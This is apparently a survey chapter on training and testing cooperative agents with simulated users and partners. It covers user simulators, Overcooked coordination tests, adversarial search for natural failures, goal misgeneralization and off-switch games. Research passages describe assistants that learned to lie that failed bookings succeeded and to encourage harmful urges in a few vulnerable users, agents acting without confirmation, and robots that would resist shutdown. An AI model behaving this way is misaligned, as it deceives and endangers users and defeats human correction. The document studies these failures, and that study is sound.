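If ordinary simulators make the task too easy, a developer can train one to be as awkward as people are. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator to do this in three stages. They first trained it to write the user's next message in human conversations. They then trained it to reproduce, as private reasoning before each reply, people's own notes on why they had sent each message and what they thought of the answer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on a range of simulation tasks. One task covered 13 kinds of awkward behaviour seen in real users, such as keeping a requirement secret, changing the goal bit by bit, or refusing to clarify a request. The simulator lost reward if it described the behaviour instead of acting it out.

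Phan and colleagues illustrate the need for such a simulator with an agent based on GPT-5.5. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of τ-bench conversations with people, but in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when one of three leading models played the customer. When either of two small models without special training played the customer, its success rate was about 15 percentage points lower than with people. With simulators trained for the role, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with people.

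Zhou and colleagues report the same figure for people, 63.6 per cent, but with an agent based on the older GPT-5.2. This may be a coincidence, but if both papers used the same conversations, part of the gap between people and simulators would come from comparing two different agents.

In the training experiment, Phan and colleagues trained one agent with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5. They tested both in eight environments, three of them new, with nine simulators that neither agent had trained with. The average score was 29.5 after training with MIMESIS and 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with every simulator, by between 1.5 and 4.6 points.

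The assistant trained with MIMESIS led by 4.3 points even when the test user was GPT-5.6, which is presumably much closer to GPT-5.5 than to MIMESIS, so similarity between the training and test users can't be the whole explanation. Realism might explain the lead, but MIMESIS is probably also more varied and more demanding than GPT-5.5. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need a simulator that is as difficult as MIMESIS, but in ways that people aren't. All nine test users were language models, so the result is evidence of better transfer between simulators, but it doesn't show whether people would notice a difference.

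A further step uses the simulator's private reasoning to coach the agent. After a conversation, another model reads what the simulator thought and said next, and writes a short note on how the agent could have answered better. The training program then checks how the note changes the probability of each word $y$ in the agent's original answer, and gives that word the weight

$$g=\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{\pi(y\mid H)}{\pi(y\mid H,h)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

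where $H$ is the conversation so far, $h$ is the note, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the note counts. With $\beta=1$, a word that the note makes twice as likely gets a weight of two thirds, and one that it makes half as likely gets one third. The agent learns more from the words with higher weights, and it never sees the notes in use.

Coaching raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1, again with all nine test users. The notes rely on thoughts a simulator made up, so the agent could have learned about MIMESIS from them rather than about users in general. The improvement with nine other simulators suggests this was not the main effect.

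### When part of the message is missing

Another way to prepare an agent for real users is to train it with simulated users who leave out information. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. They first considered using weaker language models as simulators, but a preliminary study gave no stable result. After four passes through the training tasks, agents trained with a 20- or 120-billion-parameter simulator did better with the simulator they had trained with. This pattern had disappeared after eight passes, and the differences were within the noise throughout.

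They therefore kept one simulator and removed parts of its replies. Each sentence had a fixed chance of being replaced with the word "inaudible" before it reached the agent. The simulator got no sign of this and continued as if the agent had received everything. The method changes only the information that reaches the agent, not the user's goals, knowledge or manner. It resembles a bad telephone line more than a person who forgets to mention something, because the agent can see where a sentence is missing.

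The table shows the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with ordinary GRPO. The tasks came from the retail part of τ²-bench and from ToolWOZ, which involves booking restaurants, hotels and trains.

| User in training | Shop, complete replies | Shop, 40% missing | Booking, complete replies | Booking, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
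| Complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% missing | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with incomplete replies did not reliably help the agent cope with them. The largest advantage in the table is 2.5 points, while three training runs with identical settings could differ by 6.1. Neither mixing complete and incomplete users nor gradually increasing how much was missing helped reliably. So a training partner that resembles the user in deployment is not always enough, because the agent also has to be able to learn what to do differently.

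Asking more questions isn't enough. An added instruction made the agents ask five times as often after a gap, but changed their success by less than two points. Bao and colleagues also took 150 moments where a reply seemed to have lost a detail, and continued the conversation from each in different ways. Restoring the reply raised the reward by 11.0 points. Asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41 per cent of this gain, or 25 per cent in the 105 cases where a later check confirmed that a booking detail was missing. Asking after every gap recovered only 12 per cent.

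More worryingly, training with complete replies made the agent more likely to act without confirmation. When the user's "yes" to a proposed action in the shop tasks went missing, the untrained agent asked again 74 per cent of the time and went ahead 18 per cent. After training, it went ahead 78 per cent of the time. The reward depended only on the final database, so asking again earned nothing unless it changed the result. If the missing word had been "no", the agent would have done something the user had refused.

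Bao and colleagues' own remedy changes how the agent learns from a conversation. GRPO gives every message in it the same credit, whether the agent asked for a missing date or repeated a failed search. Their method, STAGPO, makes the agent write a hidden note before each action, recording what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The program then finds moments in different attempts at the same task where the notes describe the same situation, and compares what followed. Apart from a cap on extreme values, the credit for step $t$ of attempt $i$ is

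$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\frac{G_{i,t}-\bar G}{\sigma_R}$$

where $G_{i,t}$ is the final reward, reduced by 5 per cent for each remaining turn, and $\bar G$ is its average over the matching moments. Suppose three attempts reach a point where only the day of a booking is missing. Two ask for it and succeed three and five turns later, so their values of $G$ are 0.86 and 0.77. The third books without it and fails, so its value is 0. The average is 0.54, and if $\sigma_R$ is 0.5, the guess loses 1.09 in credit while the two questions gain 0.63 and 0.46.

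When 40 per cent of the sentences were missing from the user's replies in both training and testing, STAGPO scored 76.8 per cent on the booking tasks with a 2-billion-parameter agent and 81.5 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter one. GRPO scored 72.0 and 74.8 per cent. STAGPO agents trained only with complete replies scored 72.9 and 80.8 per cent in the same test, so training with the incomplete user added 3.9 points for the smaller agent and 0.7 for the larger one, whose figures come from single runs. Bao and colleagues conclude that their method makes training with incomplete users useful, but nearly all of the larger agent's improvement over GRPO came from the learning method. The study used only simulated users and didn't test omissions that leave no trace.

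### Training without a simulated user

A developer who has real conversations can also train on them directly. Suh and colleagues cut recorded chats off after a user's message, let the assistant write the next answer, and had the judges score that answer alone, so there was no simulated reply to exploit. But this score doesn't reward a good question for the help it makes possible later. The earlier answers in each chat also come from another assistant, so the one in training never has to deal with the consequences of its own answers.

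This assistant met 61.0 per cent of the WildBench requirements, almost as many as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator and more than any of the assistants trained with the three original role-players. It has some advantage on WildBench because the test has the same form as its training. But it still scored 80.9 points with the new fine-tuned simulator as the user, compared with 76.8 for the best of the role-player-trained assistants and 82.8 for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. By these measures, training with a role-player was worse than training with no simulator. This assistant was not tested with people.

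As a compromise, Suh and colleagues also propose starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only the next few messages. Errors in the simulator would then have less time to build up, but the assistant would have less opportunity to learn from the later effects of its answers.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses neither a simulated user nor a judge. It aims to increase a person's empowerment, meaning their ability to bring about the changes they want. The method uses only text that people have already written, such as code. A language model estimates how predictable each next stretch of text is, and the assistant learns to fill in the predictable part and stop where the person has a real decision to make.

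In a small study, 18 people preferred this code assistant to a rival 78 per cent of the time (p = .015). It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31 per cent higher rate.

The method still depends on predicting what people will write. If the prediction is wrong, the assistant may fill in something the person wanted to decide. But no simulated person reacts to the assistant's suggestions during training, so it can't learn to provoke convenient reactions. It also gets no practice asking questions, which matters less for completing a line of code than for helping someone who hasn't yet explained what they want.

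## How can the failure be found before people use the agent?

A developer can find many failures before release but needs several tests, because each test covers only some of the partners and situations the agent will meet.

| Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Reward in training | Any failure that the training partner doesn't trigger |
| Cross-play with other agents | Habits that the test agents share with the training partners |
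| Human proxy | Human behaviour that the proxy never learned |
| Hand-written situations | Cases that nobody thought of, or that have no clear right answer |
| Search for natural-looking failures | Human behaviour unlike the examples that define "natural" |
| Study with people | Rare failures, and rigid habits that people work around |

### Scores with other programs

An agent can earn a high reward in training and still cooperate badly with new partners. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* scored 287 points with copies of themselves and 41 with agents from other training runs. In Forced Coordination, they scored 200 and 10. A small gap between the two scores doesn't show that an agent cooperates well either, because both scores can be low. Agents trained with a maximum-entropy population scored 38 and 43 in Forced Coordination,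 which is only about two soups per game.

Cross-play reveals only habits that the test partners don't share. Researchers often produce these partners by repeating the training with new random seeds, as in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) adds expert agents because human proxies have limited abilities, but some of these experts come from the method being tested.

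Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) checked in *ZSC-Eval* whether such tests rank training methods in the same order as tests with people. They compared five methods in two kitchens. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
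| Agents with varied preferences | 0.90 | 1.00 |

These correlations are imprecise because they compare only five methods. A random order would reach 0.60 or more about 18 per cent of the time. They also overstate how well simulated partners predict results with people, because the self-play method came last in every test, including the one with people. When that method is left out, the correlations in Counter Circuit fall to −0.8 for self-play partners and 0.2 for the human proxy. Among the other four methods, the best and worst with people swapped places when tested with self-play partners.

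The agents with varied preferences are Wang and colleagues' own test partners. Each earns the game's reward plus a bonus or penalty for certain events, such as picking up a plate. The researchers also train a best response to each partner and keep a set of partners whose best responses differ. They then divide the tested agent's score by the best response's score:

$$\frac{J(\pi, \pi_w)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_w), \pi_w)}$$

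Here $\pi$ is the tested agent, $\pi_w$ is the partner, and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi_w)$ is the best response to that partner. A score of 60 is poor if the best response earns 120 with the same partner, but very good if the best response earns 65. Relative to the best response, existing methods did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Raw scores can hide this because a skilled partner earns more with almost any agent.

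The test's close match with people's results is encouraging, but it may favour Hidden-Utility Self-Play, one of the five methods, which trains with partners built in nearly the same way. Like that method, the test needs a hand-written list of events. Testing Minecraft assistants with eight simulated builders, or chat assistants with unfamiliar simulators, is similarly limited because the next user may not behave like any of those partners.

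### Why a human proxy can mislead

A proxy represents only the behaviour it has learned. Yu and colleagues compared recorded games between people in three kitchens with games played by cloned models. They calculated each player's share of the onions put in the pots and of the soups delivered. The clones' games covered only a narrow part of the range that people's games covered.

A test with a clone of human players may miss the failure because the clone blends the people it imitates. If half of them only cook and the other half only deliver, the clone may do both in every game, so an agent that can't work with a specialist will pass the test.

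Tests with the proxy also failed to show a difference that appeared with people. In Counter Circuit, the proxy scored 110 points with the maximum-entropy agent and 107 with the hidden-utility agent, but people delivered about one more soup per game with the hidden-utility agent. The clones' narrow range is a likely reason, though the slower agents that Yu and colleagues used in the study with people may also have contributed.

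Testing with a proxy can't expose failures in situations the proxy doesn't cover. The available proxies came from kitchens with only onions, so they couldn't reveal that an agent spoils tomato soup. Testing with a scripted cook that kept putting tomatoes in the pots made that failure obvious.

Developers also use proxies to choose which agents to test with people, as Strouse and colleagues did to save money. But choosing the version with the highest proxy score favours versions that benefit from the proxy's errors, just as training with a human model favours agents that benefit from errors in that model. The developer therefore needs a different proxy for the final check.

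### Writing tests by hand

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) wrote tests for Overcooked agents modelled on the unit tests used in software engineering. A unit test checks that a piece of code gives the right result in a particular case.

They began by listing unusual states of the kitchen and unusual partners. They turned each idea into a test, a specific situation in which a person with time to think would know what the agent should do, and dropped the few ideas that had no clear answer. They wrote several versions of each test with slightly different positions, because a learned agent's behaviour can depend on irrelevant details. They also watched trained agents, played with them in deliberately odd ways, and added tests for the problems this suggested.

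One test checks whether the agent uses an object on the counter. A pot needs an onion, an onion is lying within reach, and the partner is already holding a plate. The agent should pick up the onion, whatever kind of partner it has. In another test, a stubborn partner is carrying soup to the serving counter and the agent is standing in the way. The partner won't go round, so the agent has to move.

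In a third test, the partner has stopped moving, perhaps because they have left the keyboard. A soup is ready, and the agent should deliver it without waiting for the partner to help. The agent has to remember what the partner has been doing, because a single look at the kitchen doesn't show whether the partner has paused briefly or stopped altogether.

Knott and colleagues checked the tests by running them on a hand-built planner that chooses a task and then works out how to do it. It passed 86 per cent of the tests with unusual states, 95 per cent of those with unusual partners, and 75 per cent of those meant to require memory. No trained agent scored above 65 per cent. The planner's results show that the tests can be passed, but the same researchers designed the planner and the tests, so both may rest on the same assumptions about good play.

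The 75 per cent is surprising because the planner has almost no memory. An agent can apparently pass many of the memory tests without recognising that its partner has stopped, perhaps by always doing the most urgent job. So a pass shows that the agent did the right thing, but not that it understood its partner.

The main experiment compared these tests with the validation reward, the average score agents earned with 20 simulated partners kept out of training. Ten partners were clones and ten were planners with human-like weaknesses. Knott and colleagues trained some agents from the usual starting position and others from random moments in recorded human games.

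The varied starts improved results in nearly every category of test, but the average validation reward stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners. A developer who looked only at that reward would have seen no reason to use varied starts.

Agents trained with a mixture of clones and planners earned a higher validation reward than agents trained only with clones, but their test results were almost the same. The researchers think this is because the validation partners were also a mixture of clones and planners. Almost all of the validation gain came from one of the four kitchens.

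These results show that the two measures can disagree, but not which better predicts performance with people. Knott and colleagues tried early versions of their experiments with human partners, but people's behaviour varied too much to give a clear result without huge samples. There is some reason to distrust the average score, though, because it comes from play with cloned cooks, and a cook that can't deal with a soup left on the counter isn't much use for testing whether an agent can cooperate with a person who can. The best cloned cooks passed only 21 per cent of the tests with unusual states, 45 per cent of those with unusual partners and 29 per cent of the memory tests.

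### Searching for failures that look natural

Hand-written tests can't cover problems that nobody has imagined. A developer could instead train a simulated partner to make the agent fail, but in Overcooked this partner could stand in front of the serving counter for the whole game. No agent could then deliver any soup, so the developer would learn nothing about this agent from the failure.

*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) introduces RIGID, a method that looks for partners who cause failures while still moving naturally. The paper tests RIGID on a simulated itch-scratching robot like the one used to test PALM.

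They first train a simulated person and a robot together. They then keep the simulated person fixed and train a new robot to help that person, which it does almost every time. They use forty recordings of the pair, about ten minutes in total, to define what counts as natural movement.

Next, with the robot fixed, they train a different simulated person to lower its reward. At the same time, a network called a discriminator learns to distinguish this person's movements from the recorded ones. The new person $\pi'_H$ maximises

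$$-J(\pi'_H, \pi_R) - \lambda\, D(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H)$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the robot, $\pi_H$ is the original person, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of how much the two people's movements differ. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much naturalness matters.

Suppose one way of moving lowers the robot's reward by 0.9 and has a difference $D$ of 4, while another lowers it by 0.5 and has a difference of 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they are worth 0.5 and 0.4 to the new person, who chooses the first, which is more harmful. With $\lambda = 0.2$, they are worth 0.1 and 0.3, so the person chooses the second, which is more natural.

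The researchers repeat this training 54 times with different values of $\lambda$, adding more values where naturalness changes abruptly. They plot how naturally each resulting simulated person moves against how badly the robot does with that person, then connect the outermost points. This line, the natural-adversarial frontier, shows the worst result found at each level of naturalness. A smaller area under it means a more robust robot. In some of the failures RIGID found, the robot hit the simulated person on the head.

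He and colleagues then compared these failures with what happened when people used two of the robots in virtual reality. Eight novices let the robot help them, while an expert, who was one of the researchers, tried to make it fail. All their results lay below the frontier, meaning that at the same level of naturalness, RIGID had found simulated people with whom the robot did worse. This suggests that the search can find failures that a short trial or a determined expert would miss, although the study included only one expert.

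The expert also found one robot easier to break, because just extending an arm made it rotate out of control. RIGID gave that robot the worse score too, but with only two robots, the two would agree half the time by chance.

The main weakness is that "natural" here means similar to a simulated person. Fifteen novices compared movements from RIGID with movements from the earlier users that had similar naturalness scores, and saw little difference in how closely the two sets resembled the recordings. That supports the discriminator as a measure of similarity, but it doesn't show that a patient would move as the simulated person does. The discriminator also scores one moment at a time, so it can't detect an unnatural sequence of ordinary poses. With another measure of naturalness, the search found some failures that it had missed with the first, so the frontier doesn't include every failure.

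Training the robot further on failures found this way reduced the area under the frontier from 0.630 to 0.473, and the robot still succeeded every time with the original person. PALM scored 0.668, worse than the ordinary robot, although the paper's text describes existing methods as an improvement. All these comparisons use the same kind of simulated person, so the further training may help real patients less.

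### What a small study with people can miss

Only a study with people tests the agent with the partners it is meant for, but most studies are too small to find rare failures. If one person in 100 triggers a failure, a study with 40 people has a 67 per cent chance of missing it. Even if none of the 40 has trouble, the true failure rate could be as high as 7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A developer would need about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure at least once.

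Comparing average scores also takes many games. In the tomato kitchen used by Yu and colleagues, scores had a standard deviation of about 70 points. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of one soup (20 points) would require about 190 games per agent, even if every game were independent, but each agent played 72.

People can also hide an agent's failure by adapting to it. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, Yu and colleagues found that people scored about 183 points with the Fictitious Co-Play agent and 187 with the hidden-utility agent. But people's main complaint was that players blocked each other, and only the hidden-utility agent made way. The Fictitious Co-Play agent would pick up a plate and wait beside the pot without letting the person through. A person who learns to plan around this can keep the score up while doing extra work. The scores may also have been close because, as the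 researchers believe, they were near the maximum for this kitchen.

Limiting how much people can adapt is one way to separate these explanations. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (2023) describes a study in which some people could choose their strategy while working with an agent and others had to keep to a fixed one. If one agent's score falls much more than another's when people can't change strategy, people were probably compensating for that agent's habits. Counting collisions and comparing early games with later ones would also help.

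Participants can point out problems that a score doesn't explain. In *Moving Out* (2025), a study of people and agents moving objects together, many participants reported that the agent held on to items instead of passing them. It also went to pick up small objects while a person was slowly pulling an item alone.

### An order for the tests

I would start with hand-written tests, because they are easy to repeat and a failure points to a specific problem. The developer can then pair the better versions of the agent with agents from other training runs, scripted partners and human proxies, and compare each score with that of a best response to the same partner. The developer should set some of these partners aside and not use them to choose between versions.

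The next step is to run a search like RIGID, but only on the few versions that remain, because it requires dozens of training runs. People should watch the failures it finds and judge whether a real person might behave as the simulated one did. Each believable failure can become a new hand-written test.

Studies with people come last, after the obvious faults have been fixed, so that participants' time isn't spent finding them. Participants should first explore freely, because people told to score highly may just adapt to the agent. In later sessions, they can follow fixed strategies and play repeatedly for long enough to show how their habits change. After any substantial change to the agent, the developer should repeat the earlier tests, since fixing one problem can cause another.

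An agent that passes these tests can handle the situations tested and doesn't depend on a single training partner. It probably works for most people who resemble the participants. But the tests can't rule out failures with different people or after months of use. Even if none of 40 participants experienced a failure, about 70,000 out of a million similar users still could.

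## Is the failure a wrong goal or poor coordination?

Most partner overfitting in Overcooked looks like poor coordination, because the agent still tries to make soup but works badly with its partner. Failures are harder to classify when an assistant has to infer a person's goal. If it hands over the wrong tool, it may have misjudged what the person wants, or it may be pursuing something else.

The remedy depends on whether the agent has the wrong goal or coordinates poorly. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a better model of the world should help an agent make fewer incompetent mistakes, but an agent with the wrong goal may use that model to pursue the goal more effectively.

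### The test for goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

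This example has the three features of goal misgeneralization. The training feedback was right, because only the coin earned a reward. The agent stayed competent in the new levels. Its behaviour fitted the goal of reaching the end of the level better than the intended goal. If the agent had died or got stuck, Langosco and colleagues would have called the failure a capability failure.

Some goal can be found to fit almost any behaviour, since an agent stuck against a wall is perfect at staying there. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of what the agent did, $\tau$:

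$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the behaviour if the agent pursues some reward $R$, and the second is its probability if the agent follows some fixed rule $d$. The weights $\eta$ give the prior probability of each reward and rule. If the agent scores badly and the first probability is higher, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. The classification therefore depends partly on which goals the researcher considers plausible beforehand.

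Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, by which they mean that a little extra training would be enough. Under their definition, the other goal must be a non-trivial task that the agent performs almost perfectly, but the agent doesn't have to represent that goal internally.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a later, stricter definition. The agent must act optimally for the intended reward throughout training, then act optimally for a different reward in the new situations and do very badly on the intended one. This definition is useful for proofs, but few real agents act optimally for any reward.

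*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more practical check. It measures how well an agent performs where the intended goal and the suspected goal require the same behaviour, and how well it achieves the suspected goal where the two differ. If the agent does well on both, it is still competent, so incompetence can't explain a low score on the intended goal.

### Collisions, bad guides and unwanted soup

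By these tests, the self-play agents that collide with people in Overcooked have a capability failure. They were correctly rewarded for delivering soup, but when a person blocks their way, they neither deliver it nor do any other task well. "Always walk clockwise" describes their habit, but it isn't a goal they pursue competently, since an agent standing face to face with a person isn't walking clockwise.

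Shah and colleagues studied a navigation agent that comes much closer to goal misgeneralization. It gained reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed from game to game, and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the correct order, so it learned to follow the partner and to remember the route after the partner left.

The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Its observations showed that it was losing reward, but it kept following. This is partner overfitting, and the goal "follow the partner" explains the behaviour better than "visit the spheres in the right order".

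Even so, the agent might have been trying to find the right order but wrongly trusted its guide. Its training partners had always been right, so it had little chance to learn that losing reward meant its partner was wrong. The agent's developers suggest training it with a wider range of partners, which could help in either case.

Agents fail in two different ways in the tomato kitchen. An agent that puts onions in a person's tomato soup loses points under its own training reward, so the reward isn't the cause. Whether the agent has a wrong goal or lacks skill depends partly on whether it could learn to help with tomato soup with a little extra training.

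Now suppose the agent leaves the tomatoes alone and efficiently makes onion soup in another pot, although the person would prefer tomato. The agent is competent and does what its reward encouraged, but the reward never included the person's preference. Shah and colleagues distinguish between what the designers want, the reward they write, and the goal that best describes the agent's behaviour. Here the reward doesn't match what the designers want, so the reward is at fault. If the goal that described the agent's behaviour differed from the reward, the fault would lie in how the agent generalized.

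The two faults can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. For example, an agent rewarded only for the number of soups might also learn to prefer onions, and keep using them in a kitchen where tomato soup is quicker.

The best-known application of the term to an assistant is a hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues, in which a scheduling assistant learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for its user. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, but the assistant tries to persuade her to meet at a restaurant, even though it knows what she would prefer. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, uses a similar example.

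Shah and colleagues also tested a language model, Gopher. They instructed it to give the answer to a sum once all the values were known, and showed it ten example conversations in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers first. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but behaved as if it had to ask at least one question before answering.

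Another example from Shah and colleagues shows why the training feedback matters. InstructGPT, a model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. This could be goal misgeneralization if its training contained few harmful requests. But the people rating its answers had been told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

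### A false belief or a learned goal?

The assistant that hands over whichever tool the person turns towards is harder to judge. Its simulated partner nearly always turned towards the right tool, but real people may turn at random. Suppose the assistant chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid h)\,R(a;\theta)$$

where $p(\theta\mid h)$ is its belief about what the person wants, given everything that has happened, and $R$ is what it tries to achieve. The assistant may have the right goal, giving people the tool they want, and a false belief that turning reveals which one that is. Or it may have learned a different goal, such as doing what would have satisfied the simulated person. Both lead to the same action, so watching it fail with people who turn at random can't distinguish them.

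Training may not distinguish them either. Friedl and colleagues prove that if two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a method with no preference between equally capable agents may produce one with the wrong goal. They apply this to an AI that learns to answer questions from an evaluator's feedback. Even if the evaluator is always right in training, the AI may learn to give the answers the evaluator would accept rather than the ones the AI believes. An assistant that learned to satisfy its simulated human would be a close parallel. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often.

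The two explanations are easier to separate in AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant. Its search uses the game's own reward and a separate prediction of the house the person is building. If the search chooses a wrong block because this prediction is wrong, the assistant has a false belief by construction. The assistant also accepted people's corrections, as one with the right goal should. Most trained agents don't separate beliefs from goals this clearly.

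For other assistants, an experiment could set the misleading cue against a plain statement of the goal. In training, the simulated person would either turn towards a tool or ask for it, never both. When turning, the person would turn towards the right tool 95 per cent of the time. When the person asked, the assistant would hear the right tool 99 per cent of the time over a clear line and 80 per cent of the time over a bad one.

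In the test, the person would turn towards one tool and ask for the other. If the two signals' errors are independent and each tool is equally likely beforehand, the requested tool is about 84 per cent likely to be the right one when the request is clear, but only 17 per cent likely when it comes over the bad line. An assistant whose goal is to provide the right tool should therefore follow the request when it is clear and the turn when the line is bad. An assistant whose goal is to hand over whatever the person faces would follow the turn both times.

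Training on each signal separately matters, because a test in which the signals conflict doesn't reveal the goal by itself. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it mostly followed colour rather than shape, but nothing in its training had shown which of them mattered.

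The assistant might also follow the turn because it never learned to combine conflicting signals. To check this, the researchers could give it two conflicting requests, one over each line. They could also train it to predict which tool the person will use. If it hands over a hammer after correctly predicting a spanner, a false belief is an unlikely explanation. If it hands over a hammer after predicting a hammer, it has probably misread the person.

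Researchers could ask a chat assistant what the user wants and check whether its answer fits. But Friedl and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, because the assistant may have learned to describe the user's wishes in whatever way an evaluator would accept.

### When the simulated user's approval is the reward

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a failure with a different cause. They trained language models to win the approval of simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, and the researchers then trained it to produce more of the answers users liked best and fewer of those they liked least.

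In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The assistant learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another set, users described harmful urges to an assistant acting as a therapist. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but a few gave them when the assistant encouraged the urges. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while treating the others appropriately.

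The assistant did what its reward encouraged, so this isn't goal misgeneralization. Williams and colleagues identify imperfect feedback as the root cause. The failure would be partner overfitting only if the behaviour stopped working with real people. Some people may well respond as the simulated users did, and the assistant would keep earning their approval while doing harm, so better transfer from simulated users to people would increase the harm.

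The obvious remedies had mixed results. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead. Adding ordinary safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues consider some of the set-ups unrealistic, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback from people led models to mislead their evaluators.

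### What false confidence does to deference

A false belief about the person is less harmful if the person can still stop the assistant. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, but the robot doesn't know $U$. Switching off is worth 0.

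If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But if the robot is certain of $U$, waiting for a person who sometimes makes mistakes can only make the expected outcome worse.

For a robot whose uncertainty about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the benefit of waiting over its best alternative is

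$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the person allows the action, so the expectation measures how strongly the person's decision depends on the action's value. $C$ is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done. The robot therefore has a reason to wait only if it is uncertain and thinks the person's decision is informative.

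Suppose an action is worth 10 points if the person wants it and −20 if not, and the person makes the right decision 90 per cent of the time. If the robot assigns probability $p$ to the person wanting the action, acting immediately is worth $30p-20$ on average and waiting for the person to decide is worth $11p-2$. Acting immediately is better when $p$ exceeds about 94.7 per cent.

A robot that has learned from a simulated human that a cue is right 95 per cent of the time will therefore act without waiting for correction, because it expects 8.50 points from acting and 8.45 from waiting. If real people give the cue at random, this overconfidence makes the robot lose 5 points on average, when waiting would have gained 3.5.

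Later work finds that uncertainty and deference remain connected under other assumptions about the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't always enough. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result that even a robot with the right goal may resist being switched off if it has information the person lacks.

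### Does wider uncertainty restore deference?

The robot's uncertainty also has to cover the things that matter to the person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes simulated robots that infer a person's preferences from orders and may disobey an order that seems mistaken. When a robot's model left out some of the things the person cared about, the robot obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made robots obey more than they needed to, but they still did better than robots that always obeyed.

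Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first few orders and checks whether the model can explain each one separately. If the model often can't, the robot stops inferring preferences and just obeys.

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such a check can miss other errors. For example, a robot might treat a good action and a bad one as the same. It would then predict the person's choices perfectly and still take the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

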